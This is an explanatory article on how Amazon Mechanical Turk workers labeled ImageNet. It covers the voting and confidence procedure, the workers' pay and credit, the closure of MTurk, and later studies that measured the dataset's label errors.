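# How Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Labeled the ImageNet Dataset

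## The labeling job and the workers who did it

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in some 21,800 categories, from red foxes to spatulas. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began it at Princeton in 2007 and continued it at Stanford, to help teach computers to recognize objects. To learn to recognize foxes, a program needs many pictures that people have already labeled as foxes. Researchers then test the program on labeled pictures it has not seen. Li's team hired about 49,000 people to do the labeling through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

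Earlier image collections were small. Caltech101, which Li had worked on as a graduate student, held about 9,000 pictures, and the European test set PASCAL VOC held about 30,000, according to *Where have we been?*, a 2017 retrospective talk by Li and Jia Deng. Deng was Li's first doctoral student at Princeton and built ImageNet with her. Most of the field was trying to improve its algorithms at the time, but Li thought it needed more data. She told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI*, that she got the idea partly from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who had written about the enormous number of objects young children learn to recognize.

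ImageNet became famous in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won its annual image-recognition contest with AlexNet. AlexNet is a neural network, a program that learns which visual patterns matter. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) credits AlexNet's win, by an unexpectedly large margin, with putting neural networks back at the center of AI research.

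The name "ImageNet" can refer to either the full dataset or a subset of it. The full dataset, ImageNet-21K, has 21,841 categories and about 14.2 million images in its fall 2011 version. The subset, ImageNet-1K, was used for the contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, and has 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million training images and another 150,000 for validation and testing. Most of the images the workers labeled are therefore outside the subset that made ImageNet famous. The full dataset has categories at every level of generality, so "mammal" and "German shepherd" each have their own images, while no category in the subset contains another. Most research has used only the subset. In 2017, Li and Deng remarked that most work still trained on 1 million of the 15 million images.

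### WordNet and the search results

The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, WordNet is organized by meaning rather than by word. Each meaning has one entry, a "synset" (short for synonym set), which lists all the words that express it, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh." A word with several meanings appears in several synsets. One synset for "keyboard" refers to a rack with hooks for hanging keys, so a worker who clicked on computer keyboards for that synset would have been wrong.

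WordNet also arranges the synsets in a hierarchy. "Chair" sits under "seat", "seat" under "furniture", and so on up to "entity", the root of all nouns. Of WordNet's roughly 117,000 synsets, ImageNet used only the nouns, which number more than 80,000. In *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to fill most of these with an average of 500 to 1,000 pictures each. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, had told Li of an earlier plan to give every word in the database a single picture. According to Hanna and colleagues, that plan failed because the task was too big. Li reused its name for a project that called for several hundred times as many pictures.

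The team's software sent each synset's words to several search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results. Most of these candidate images were wrong, so people had to check every one. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a statement from a group that includes Li and Deng, explains that search engines of the time could not recognize what a picture showed and relied mostly on captions and tags. In a 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li gave figures for the 1,180 synsets under "mammal". The average synset had 10,500 candidates, and on average 26 percent of a synset's candidates were correct. The share was 80 percent for the bottlenose dolphin, 4 percent for the walrus, and 1 percent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

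### Nineteen years of looking

The same talk has the team's estimate of how long the looking would take. It assumed 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidate images each. Between two and five people would have to check every image, and the calculation used three. A person can take in a picture in a single glance of about a fifth of a second, so the team allowed two images a second:

40,000 synsets × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years.

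That is 19 years for one person working around the clock, or 83 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Li concluded on her slide that "no graduate students would want to do this project!"

The team first tried using Princeton undergraduates, planning the job as a kind of psychology experiment in which students looked at pictures for pay. Li told Ferriss that the students were expensive, and that even with unlimited money the work would have taken too long. The team then tried having software do part of the sorting, with help from people. Li and Deng say they dropped this approach because a dataset made by machine can only be as good as the best algorithms of its day. ImageNet was supposed to push algorithms beyond that point.

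In summer 2008, the team found MTurk. One of Li's graduate students suggested it, according to Digitopoly's *A review of Fei-Fei Li's book The Worlds I See* (2024). Li remembers logging in with her own Amazon account to see what the work was like, and the first task she tried was copying wine bottle labels.

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005. Businesses and researchers ("requesters") posted small tasks and set a fee for each. Approved workers anywhere in the world chose tasks, did them in a web browser and collected the fee if the requester accepted the result. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because it gave people jobs that computers could not yet do. In the basic ImageNet task, workers saw a page of candidate images for one synset and clicked on the ones that matched it. Several workers voted on each image, and a program turned their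 votes into a label.

MTurk let many people work at once, but the total amount of work stayed the same. Li's slide divides the 19 years by N, the number of people working in parallel, and puts N between 100 and 1,000. The job would take about ten weeks with 100 people or about one week with 1,000, but in practice it took close to two years.

### Dates and head counts

According to counts Li gave in 2010, ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million in more than 6,000 synsets in December 2008, and 11 million in more than 15,000 synsets in April 2010. That is a fairly steady 500,000 to 600,000 accepted images a month.

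Other accounts give other dates. The 2017 slides have "2007-2010" next to the number of MTurk workers. Li took up the project in 2007, but labeling began in July 2008, and the MTurk work cannot have started in 2007 if the team only discovered crowdsourcing in summer 2008. Yang and colleagues say that the team constructed ImageNet in 2009, the year of the first paper, when the collection had 3.2 million images. Some of the checking must have come after April 2010, which is often given as the end of the labeling. That is the date of the last count in Li's talk, and the fall 2011 version has about 3 million more images.

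The reported worker totals differ, most likely because the earliest covers only the first year and a half of the project and the later two cover all of it. This explanation does not appear in any of the three sources. Li's 2010 talk gives "more than 25,000" workers, on a slide about the US economy in 2008 and 2009. The 2017 slides give 49,000 workers from 167 countries for the whole project. Yang and colleagues wrote "over 50K" in 2019, which is most likely the 49,000 figure rounded up, though it could include people who joined later.

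### How much work was it for each person?

The team has not given this figure, but it can be roughly estimated from the published totals. The estimate requires the number of candidate images, the number of votes on each, and the workers' speed.

Yang and colleagues put the number of candidate images at over 160 million but give no breakdown. The figure is believable, since it works out to about 7,300 candidates for each of the 21,841 synsets, somewhat below the 10,000 the team had planned for. Speaking more loosely, Li told Ferriss that workers labeled "billions of images", which is hard to reconcile with the written figure even if she was counting votes rather than images.

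The only figure for votes per image is the planning assumption of two to five. In their 2019 critical essay *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen say that workers sorted an average of 50 images a minute, citing John Markoff's November 2012 article in the *New York Times*. That figure comes from a journalist writing after the main labeling effort, and it is less than half the speed in the team's plan. At 50 images a minute, the team's 19-year estimate would have been about 46 years.

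With these inputs, the workers cast between 320 million and 800 million votes. For 49,000 people, that is about 6,500 to 16,300 votes each, or roughly two to five hours of work, for a total of between 107,000 and 267,000 hours. Over the 21 months from July 2008 to April 2010, only 7 to 17 people were working on average at any given moment, day and night. This helps explain why the work took nearly two years instead of the planned ten weeks or less.

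The average of two to five hours probably describes almost none of the 49,000 workers. Workers on MTurk chose their own tasks, so someone who tried one page of pictures and never returned counted as one worker, just like someone who labeled pictures every evening for a month. If, for illustration, a tenth of the workers cast four fifths of the votes, those 4,900 people would have averaged between 17 and 44 hours each, and everyone else between half an hour and a little over an hour. The team has given totals but not the distribution of work, so the real split could be milder or more extreme. The split matters for the argument about pay because a low rate affects someone who lives on the income much more than someone who tries the job briefly.

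### Who the workers were and what they earned

Most MTurk workers lived in the United States, according to The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*, so ImageNet's workers may not have been spread evenly across the 167 countries. But the article describes MTurk as a whole, and ImageNet's workers could have differed.

The team's pay rate is harder to establish. Li's 2010 slides, the 2017 slides and the 2019 statement don't give the price of a task, and Li didn't mention one when she described the hiring to Ferriss. For MTurk in general, the research organization New Design Congress cites an estimated average of $2 an hour, in a passage about the platform as of 2018. If ImageNet had paid that rate, a worker at the reported speed would have earned one cent for every 15 pictures judged. The average worker would have earned between $4 and $11 in total, and the whole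 job would have cost between $210,000 and $530,000 in wages. These sums are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the $2 average covers all kinds of tasks and dates from years later.

Li raised the question of exploitation herself in the 2010 talk, asking on one slide, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She answered with charts from a survey of MTurk workers that Panos Ipeirotis of New York University had published that February, and on one chart she marked the income of a typical Stanford graduate student. On the next slide, she presented the 25,000 people her team had hired alongside the US economy of 2008 and 2009, then in recession. She seems to have argued that MTurk workers were ordinary people whose incomes could be compared to a student's, and that the project had offered them work when work was scarce.

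This answers the charge about chained prisoners but does little to answer the charge of low pay. A person's income doesn't show what a particular task paid, and the survey covered MTurk users in general. The two halves of the answer are also in tension, because the recession made the offer of work more valuable but left people with fewer alternatives and more willing to accept less.

In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, former MTurk worker Krystal Kauffman (2026) disputes the long-standing argument from Amazon and its defenders that the marketplace was never meant to provide a full-time job and that workers chose to accept the pay. MTurk was her full-time job, and she writes that she had "no meaningful choice" because an illness had forced her to work from home when few employers allowed it. She says that a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines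 but that the work was typically underpaid. She also describes requesters rejecting finished work in bulk, and Amazon suspending accounts because two members of a household shared an internet address. Her account begins in 2015, so it is evidence about the marketplace and not about ImageNet's tasks, but ImageNet's workers used the same platform and were in the same weak position relative to requesters.

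Critics' second complaint is about credit. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) studied the main texts about ImageNet's creation and impact. They write in the abstract that the project's assumptions rest on three themes, one of which is "making certain types of data labor invisible". In their 2020 essay, Hanna and colleagues had asked whether the people who annotated such datasets were fully recognized and fairly paid, but did not answer the question.

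The team's slides partly support the complaint. The 2010 talk opens with a page headed "is team work!" that names professors, graduate students and a company that helped with MTurk, but no workers. The closing list of contributors in the 2017 slides has 34 names, followed by a line for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers", so Li and Deng did thank the workers publicly, though only as a total. The critics' case on pay is weaker for ImageNet itself, because nobody in this argument has given a rate for its tasks. If the rate was close to the MTurk average, the critics are right, and the team could settle the matter by publishing it.

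### The closing of MTurk

ImageNet was an early sign of how much labeling AI would need, and the work later moved to specialized companies. Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* notes that MTurk was the main platform of its kind in 2009, but that by the time of the article there were many labeling firms with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital. MTurk grew to more than 500,000 workers in over 190 countries, but the worker group Turkopticon says it had been in decline for years.

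In July 2026 Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers, and in late August it announced that the service would close on September 30. Amazon said in its notice that it regularly evaluates its programs and decided on the closure "following an assessment", but it gave no more specific reason. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) points to competition from firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, and to a 2023 study in which 46 percent of MTurk workers were using chatbots to do their tasks. Requesters who pay for human judgment have little use for chatbot answers. Amazon has not confirmed TechSpot's explanation.

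According to Kauffman, only a fraction of the workers saw the notice on their screens, and most of those she met heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed all the workers on August 27, about a month before the closing date. It thanked them for "helping shape the crowdsourcing space" and asked them to update their payment details.

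## How workers' votes became labels

### Gathering the candidates

In 2008, a search engine returned between a few hundred and a thousand pictures per query, but the team wanted about 10,000 candidate images for each synset, so it ran many queries for each one, as Deng, Dong and colleagues explain in *ImageNet*. It searched for every synonym in the synset, so a search for German shepherds also used "German police dog" and "Alsatian". It then added words from parent synsets to the queries, but only if those words also appeared in the synset's WordNet definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Finally, it translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the versions of WordNet in those languages.

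A 2009 ImageNet poster lists the search engines as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Before the software removed duplicates within the synset, one query to the four engines could return at most about 4,000 images for "whippet". The two longer queries raised the limit to 12,000, and the translations raised it further. The number of candidates still depended on what was on the web. In her 2010 talk, Li reported 118,500 candidates for "humankind" and 90 for *Algeripithecus minutus*, a fossil primate.

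Deng reports in his Princeton dissertation, *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (2012), that the average number of candidate images per synset was over 10,000 in 2009 and had reached 16,000 by fall 2011. That made a total of 353 million candidates, but only about 160 million went through MTurk. Yang and colleagues' figure of 160 million candidates is therefore most likely the number workers checked, not the number the software downloaded.

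About one in eleven of the checked images ended up in ImageNet. Mammals seem to have been an easy subject, since about a quarter of their candidate images were correct.

### The task screen

The task showed the definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia above a grid of candidate images. The basic instruction was "Click on the good images." Clicking on an image moved it to a panel on the right. According to Deng, one submission covered 250 images, which is about five minutes' work at the reported 50 images a minute. At the busiest time, workers sent in up to 5,000 submissions a day, or 1.25 million judgments.

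To keep the pictures varied, the team told workers to accept any picture that contained the object, even if something partly hid it, the scene was cluttered or there were several objects. A program trained only on pictures of foxes in the middle of the frame may not recognize a fox behind a bush.

Li lists three additions to the basic screen, including links to Wikipedia and Google, which would have helped workers who had never heard of an animal such as the fanaloka.

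Another was a quiz on the definition before voting, because some workers did not read or understand it. Her examples are "keyboard", in the sense of a holder for keys, and "box", in the sense of a marked area on a ball field where the batter or catcher stands. Extra votes would not have helped, because if most of the candidates for "keyboard" are computer keyboards and most workers skip the definition, ten workers will agree on the wrong pictures as easily as two.

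The last addition let workers give more feedback, including that a synset could not be pictured. Deng and colleagues give the example of "two-year-old horse". Few people could tell a horse's age from a photograph. On the basic screen, a worker who noticed this problem could only click on some horses or on none, and the team could not have distinguished either response from an ordinary vote.

### Planted images and rejected work

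Devopedia's *ImageNet*, an encyclopedia article, describes a further check that comes from a different job, in which MTurk workers labeled 9,600 images for attributes such as "red" and "round". According to the notes to that set in ImageNet (2010), each task had 100 images, including six "gold standard" images with known answers, and a worker who got more than two of those six wrong had to start again.

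The main labeling job did include planted images. The 2009 paper does not mention them, but Deng describes them in his dissertation. The team took images that earlier workers had clearly accepted or rejected, mixed them into later tasks, and compared each worker's answers with the known ones. The team rejected completely unacceptable submissions and did not pay for them. Deng does not say how many images the team planted or how many mistakes it allowed.

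The team rejected about 10 percent of submissions, which Deng attributes to spammers. At the peak rate, that would be up to 500 rejections a day. Without a check, someone who clicked at random could have earned as much as a careful worker. But the known answers used for this check came from other workers' votes, not from experts, so a worker who knew more than the crowd could in principle fail. The risk was probably small, because the team planted only images it was confident about.

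### Why the number of votes varied

The planted images could catch careless workers, but careful workers also disagreed. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. They split three to three on one picture and four to two on another, and were unanimous on the third. Workers agreed much more readily on whether a picture showed a cat of any kind.

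A fixed rule, such as the majority of five votes, would therefore have been too strict for some synsets and too lax for others. The team let the number of votes depend on the synset:

1. The software drew a random sample of the synset's candidate images, and at least 10 workers voted on each one.
2. From these votes, the software calculated a confidence table for the synset. The table gives the probability that an image is good for each combination of yes and no votes.
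3. Workers then voted on the remaining candidates. The software kept asking for votes on an image until the table gave a confidence that met a preset threshold.

Deng gives the mathematics behind the table. Each image has a number *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen worker would say yes to it. The image counts as good if *p* is above 0.5, meaning that most workers would accept it. The large sample shows how common each value of *p* is in the synset, since an image with eight yes votes out of ten has a *p* of roughly 0.8. If *q(p)* is the share of images with a given *p*, then after *Y* yes votes and *N* no votes:

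confidence = [sum of *q(p)* × *p*^*Y* × (1 − *p*)^*N* over values of *p* above 0.5] ÷ [the same sum over all values of *p*]

The top line is the probability of getting these votes from a good image, and the bottom line is the probability of getting them from any image.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why harder synsets need more votes. Suppose 30 percent of the candidate images are good, nine in ten workers say yes to a good image, and one in ten says yes to a bad one. One yes vote raises the probability that an image is good from 30 to 79 percent, and a second raises it to 97 percent. In a harder synset, seven in ten workers might say yes to a good image and three in ten to a bad one. One yes vote would then raise the probability from 30 to only 50 percent, a second to 70 percent, and a third to 84 percent.

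Similar voting data can measure how hard a synset is. The ImageNet poster scores each image by how much its voters disagreed, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. An image with eight yes votes out of ten scores 0.72, and one with three out of ten scores 0.88. A synset's score is the average of its images' scores. The synsets with the least disagreement tended to be at the level people normally use to name things, such as "bird" rather than "vertebrate" or "sparrow".

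### "Cat" and "Burmese cat"

Deng and colleagues published part of the confidence table for two synsets:

| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

"ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database" does not give the confidence threshold. If it was 0.90, a "cat" image needed two yes votes and a "Burmese cat" image needed three, provided nobody voted no. If one of the first three voters said no, the image fell short of the threshold in both synsets and needed more votes.

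The difference between the synsets is clearer in odds, the probability that an image is good divided by the probability that it is not. For "cat", the odds are 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, after one yes vote and 0.97 to 0.03, or about 32 to 1, after two, so the second vote multiplied them by about 5.7. For "Burmese cat", the odds rose from about 2.2 to 1 to about 4.9 to 1, a factor of only about 2.2. A yes vote for "Burmese cat" is weaker evidence because workers also say yes to many pictures that most of their colleagues would reject.

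Each further yes vote also tends to add less. The third one for "Burmese cat" multiplied the odds by about 1.8. In Deng's model, this is because the bad images that get two yes votes are mostly ones that nearly half of all workers would wrongly accept, so the next worker has a good chance of accepting them too.

The table also shows the drawbacks of a fixed rule. Suppose that three workers had voted on every image and two yes votes had been enough to accept it. Among "Burmese cat" images accepted by two votes to one, about 32 percent would have been bad by the team's own standard, compared with 15 percent for "cat". Asking five workers each time would have reduced the errors, but many of the extra votes on "cat" images would have been unnecessary, since two yes votes already give 97 percent confidence. One extra vote on each of the 160 million images would have taken about 53,000 hours at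 50 images a minute.

Most candidates were wrong, so quick rejections probably saved even more work than quick acceptances. After one no vote, a "cat" candidate had a 7 percent chance of being good. Deng and colleagues do not say whether the 90 percent threshold also applied to rejections. If it did, one no vote was enough to reject a "cat" candidate, while a "Burmese cat" candidate needed at least three.

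### What the votes could not catch

In Deng's model, a confidence of 0.97 means a 97 percent chance that most MTurk workers would say the picture shows a cat. That is almost the same as the chance that it does show a cat, but for a rare breed the two chances can differ widely. If most workers mistake another brown cat for a Burmese, the model accepts the image as a Burmese, and more votes only raise the confidence score for the wrong label.

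One of Li's figures may reflect this. She reports that 74 percent of the candidates for "Burmese cat" were correct, compared with 59 percent for "domestic cat". The search results for "Burmese cat" may have been better because people who name the breed in a caption usually know their cats. But if the figure came from workers' votes, workers who accepted any brown cat as a Burmese would also have raised it. Only someone who knows the breed could tell which explanation is right.

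*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) argues that this weakness comes from the question workers were asked. They judged one proposed label at a time, without knowing the other categories. ImageNet-1K has 24 breeds of terrier, and most people cannot tell them all apart. A worker asked about one breed and shown a similar one will probably click on it. If the search engine returned the wrong terrier, the voting was therefore unlikely to correct the error, and the label depended more on the search results than on the workers.

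Asking about one label also meant that workers could not suggest a better one. "Pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) and "military uniform" are both categories in ImageNet-1K. A worker asked whether a photograph of a soldier contained a pickelhaube could correctly say yes, even if the uniform filled most of the picture. For 10,000 images from ImageNet-1K, Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers to choose all the labels that applied from a shortlist. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two categories. The original workers had not made a mistake on these images, since the team had told them to ignore other objects. But the dataset gives each image only one label, so a program that names another object in the image is marked wrong.

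The procedure could also reject good images. A picture that workers stayed divided over did not get the convincing majority it needed, so the procedure favored pictures that were easy to recognize. This worked against the instruction to accept hidden and cluttered objects. The team later wanted to use rejected candidates in the contest as examples of pictures without a given object, but a picture could contain the object and still not get enough yes votes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that these images had to go through another manual check first.

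### Synsets that could not be pictured

For some synsets, no image won a majority. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the synset "cannot be easily illustrated by images". In a footnote, they say the search may instead have found too few suitable candidates, but they call this rare because they had searched so widely.

It may have been less rare than they thought. Another footnote in the same paper says that about 20 percent of synsets had very few images, and gives a shortage of pictures on the web as one of two reasons, with "vespertilian bat" as the example. If only 1 percent of the 90 candidates for *Algeripithecus minutus* were good, as with the fanaloka, there would be about one good picture. Workers might also reject good pictures of an animal they do not know. The feedback option could help here, because workers can use it to report that a synset cannot be pictured, which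 a page of "no" votes would not explain.

The majority test can flag a synset on which workers disagree, but it can also accept a picture that does not show what the word means if most workers agree on it. For example, if most people have the same idea of what a two-year-old horse looks like, some photographs will get a majority of votes even though none of the workers can tell the horse's age.

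## How accurate the labels are

### The team's own checks

Deng and colleagues tested the labels in 2009 on 80 synsets, drawn at random from every level of the mammal and vehicle branches. A separate group of people judged whether each image belonged in its synset. The average precision, or share of images that belonged, was 99.7 percent.

Based on the average synset size in the two branches, the sample had roughly 50,000 to 60,000 images. Those branches contained only 1,690 of the 5,247 synsets ImageNet had at the time, and the check left out birds, fish, flowers, tools and six other branches. Deng and colleagues do not say who the judges were or whether they knew more about animals than the workers did.

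Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 images from the contest's test set by hand and found 5 errors, again an accuracy of 99.7 percent. Five errors in a sample of that size are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.1 to 0.8 percent. They wrote that most of the remaining errors in the dataset were in narrow categories, such as species of birds. They considered these errors a trade-off for labeling so many images on a reasonable budget, which meant hiring non-experts.

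The contest check may have missed some errors. The paper also discusses the 5 errors when it compares a trained human annotator with GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 contest. Each made five guesses per image and was marked correct if one matched the ImageNet label. The person, the program or both failed on 148 of the 1,500 images, and the team then inspected these failures. If the team looked closely only at those 148, it would have missed any wrong label that both had included in their guesses, which could happen because five guesses are enough to cover several similar breeds of dog.

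### Repeating the procedure with new images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the labeling procedure to see whether programs that did well on ImageNet would do as well on new pictures. They took Flickr images uploaded at around the same time as the originals and showed them to MTurk workers with instructions based on ImageNet's. At least 10 workers judged each image. The same workers also judged images from ImageNet-1K's validation set, the 50,000 images on which most researchers test their programs. For each of the 1,000 categories, Recht and colleagues then picked ten new images with about the same distribution of votes as the validation images.

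Programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, called ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent for the best program and from 57 to 44 percent for AlexNet. The ranking of the programs hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less. This is evidence against the theory that years of testing on the same images had produced programs that worked only on those images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

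They had removed wrongly labeled images from the new set by hand, so bad labels there are an unlikely cause of the drop. The experiment is more informative about how much a test's difficulty depends on the workers' votes. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing images:

| Rule for choosing ten images per category | Average share of workers who clicked on an image | Average change in accuracy |
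|---|---|---|
| Votes spread as in the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers clicked on the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest share of clicks | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, replied that chance in the workers' votes explained most of the original drop. They compare the problem to matching coins. If you flip a pile of ordinary coins ten times each, a few will come up heads every time and look like two-headed coins. If you flip those few again, about half the flips will be tails. In the same way, some mediocre Flickr pictures got high scores from ten workers by chance. The original images had already passed one selection, so more of their high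 scores were deserved. Matching the two sets by score therefore paired good original images with these mediocre Flickr pictures.

In a simplified model from the paper, the quality of the new test set depends on how many workers vote on each image. With the paper's illustrative values and *n* votes per image, a share *n* ÷ (*n* + 4) of the test set has the intended quality, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered candidates. That share is 71 percent with 10 votes and 91 percent with 40.

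Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 votes per image. On average, 85.2 percent of workers accepted an original image and 80.7 percent accepted a new one, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71 and 73 percent. After a correction for the remaining noise, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues' own data also supported the explanation, since using 5 votes per image instead of 10 widened the drop from 12 to 14 points.

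The figure for the original images rose from 71 to 85 percent even though workers were asked the same question. Engstrom and colleagues had changed other things, and their screening of workers for a good record probably accounts for part of the rise. This matters for ImageNet because its confidence tables allowed for lucky votes, but not for mistakes that most workers shared.

### One label at a time

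Tsipras and colleagues looked for such shared mistakes in 10,000 validation images. For each image, they combined the ImageNet label with the top five predictions from each of ten programs, which gave about 14 different labels per image. MTurk workers then judged each label separately, as in the original job. For nearly 40 percent of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's.

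This does not mean that 40 percent of the labels were wrong, because a picture of a dog with a ball can correctly have two labels. But workers often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, for images in which people saw only one object. When other workers saw the most likely labels side by side and had to pick one per object, they chose far fewer. Because the pictures were the same and the workers were still non-experts, much of the confusion came from the question the first workers were asked.

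Even when the new workers saw the labels side by side, their choice for the main object matched ImageNet's label on only about 80 percent of the images. Some of the mismatches are probably the workers' mistakes, since someone who cannot tell terriers apart may reject a correct label.

Other mismatches came from the category list. ImageNet-1K has both "rifle" and "assault rifle", and both "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". The tasks for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" had overlapping Wikipedia links. For some confusing pairs, none of the programs Tsipras and colleagues tested could tell the two categories apart much better than chance.

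### Counting the wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that about 6 percent of the validation labels were wrong. They used a trained program to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 images, those for which it rated another category much more likely than the given label. Five MTurk workers then compared each flagged image with sample pictures of both categories and said whether it showed the labeled category, the program's alternative, both or neither. The original label failed this check on 2,916 images, or 5.8 percent of the whole set.

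Of those 2,916 images, workers agreed on the program's alternative for 1,428 and on "neither" for 293, and they reached no majority on 598. On the other 597, most workers saw both objects, so the original label was incomplete but not wrong. Excluding these 597 images lowers the error rate to 4.6 percent. However, nobody checked the 44,560 images the program had not flagged. The program had learned from ImageNet's training labels, so it could easily have missed errors that were also common in those labels.

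The most thorough relabeling was published in August 2026, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues. Working at the Czech Technical University in Prague, they relabeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch to create ReImageNet. The researchers trained seven annotators, who worked through the categories in related groups, such as birds. Before labeling a group, the annotators studied its pictures and wrote a working definition of each category. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. AI models suggested boxes and likely labels, which the annotators could accept or ignore. For difficult animals, the annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs.

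They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were incorrect, that 33.3 percent of the images had several valid labels, and that 3.8 percent had no object from any of the 1,000 categories. The published counts show that the 12 percent includes the 3.8 percent:

2,763 images with one valid label, a different one + 1,387 with several, none of them the original + 1,886 with none = 6,036 of 50,000, or 12.1 percent

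Only 57 percent of the images had exactly one valid label and already carried it.

Labeling problems also affect categories other than obscure animals. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, relabeled images from 625 categories and left out most of the wildlife that takes an expert to identify. About 5 percent of those images still had no correct category.

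The new labels change some programs' scores much more than others'. On images with at least one valid label, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rises from 72.5 to 77.6 percent, while EVA-02, a leading program trained on ImageNet labels, gains only 0.05 points. This is probably because programs trained on ImageNet learn its labeling mistakes, and are scored as correct under the original labels when they repeat them. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect in 2021, with larger programs reproducing the dataset's systematic errors more than smaller ones did.

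ReImageNet also has errors. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and all had a European background, which may have affected how they labeled categories such as "abaya", a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. The AI suggestions may have biased them toward particular labels, and a mistake in a category's definition affects every image in that category. A second round of checking was still under way when the paper appeared, but Volkov and colleagues expected only minor changes. They make no claim about the 1.28 million training images.

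The estimated error rate depends heavily on who judges the labels, as a comparison with an older relabeling shows. In ReaL, a 2020 project by Beyer and colleagues, people accepted or rejected labels that programs had proposed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calculates that 15.7 percent of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1 percent according to ReImageNet, excluding images on which the annotators were unsure. But their verdicts on the original label match for only 86 percent of images, so the label is wrong according to both on only about 6 percent: (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) ÷ 2 = 6.4.

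Programs provide some further evidence that many of the errors are real. Guo found 1,892 images on which all 66 programs trained on ImageNet labels disagreed with the original label. According to ReImageNet, the original label was wrong for 61 percent of those it could settle. The two results are not fully independent, because AI models also helped ReImageNet's annotators.

### How both 99.7 percent and 12 percent could be reported

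If 12 percent of the labels were wrong, a sample of 1,500 images should have contained about 180 errors. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The conflict is over images that do not show the labeled object at all. Images with several valid labels cannot explain it. One validation image labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a phone, and Volkov and colleagues count its label as correct, as the 2009 judges would have.

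Part of the explanation is that the 2009 judges only checked an existing label, while the Prague annotators had to decide which of the 1,000 categories fit. One validation image is labeled "Saharan horned viper", and a person asked whether it shows one will see a horned desert snake and probably say yes. But the categories also include the sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The Prague annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder".

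The annotator in the contest check chose among all 1,000 categories but had five guesses per picture. That person also learned the categories partly from 13 sample pictures of each from ImageNet's training set. If the samples for a category included the wrong animal, the annotator would have learned to accept that animal as correct.

The 2009 check also used different categories. Its 80 synsets included broad ones near the top of the hierarchy, and few people would misjudge whether a picture shows a vehicle. ImageNet-1K has many more fine distinctions, including about 120 breeds of dog. The difference in categories cannot explain the result of the contest check, which used the same 1,000 categories as ReImageNet.

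The judges' knowledge and time probably mattered most. The original workers reportedly judged about 50 images a minute. The contest annotator practiced on 500 images first and then took about a minute per image. Even so, 37 percent of that person's errors came from confusing similar categories. The Prague annotators had no time limit when studying a category and could look things up.

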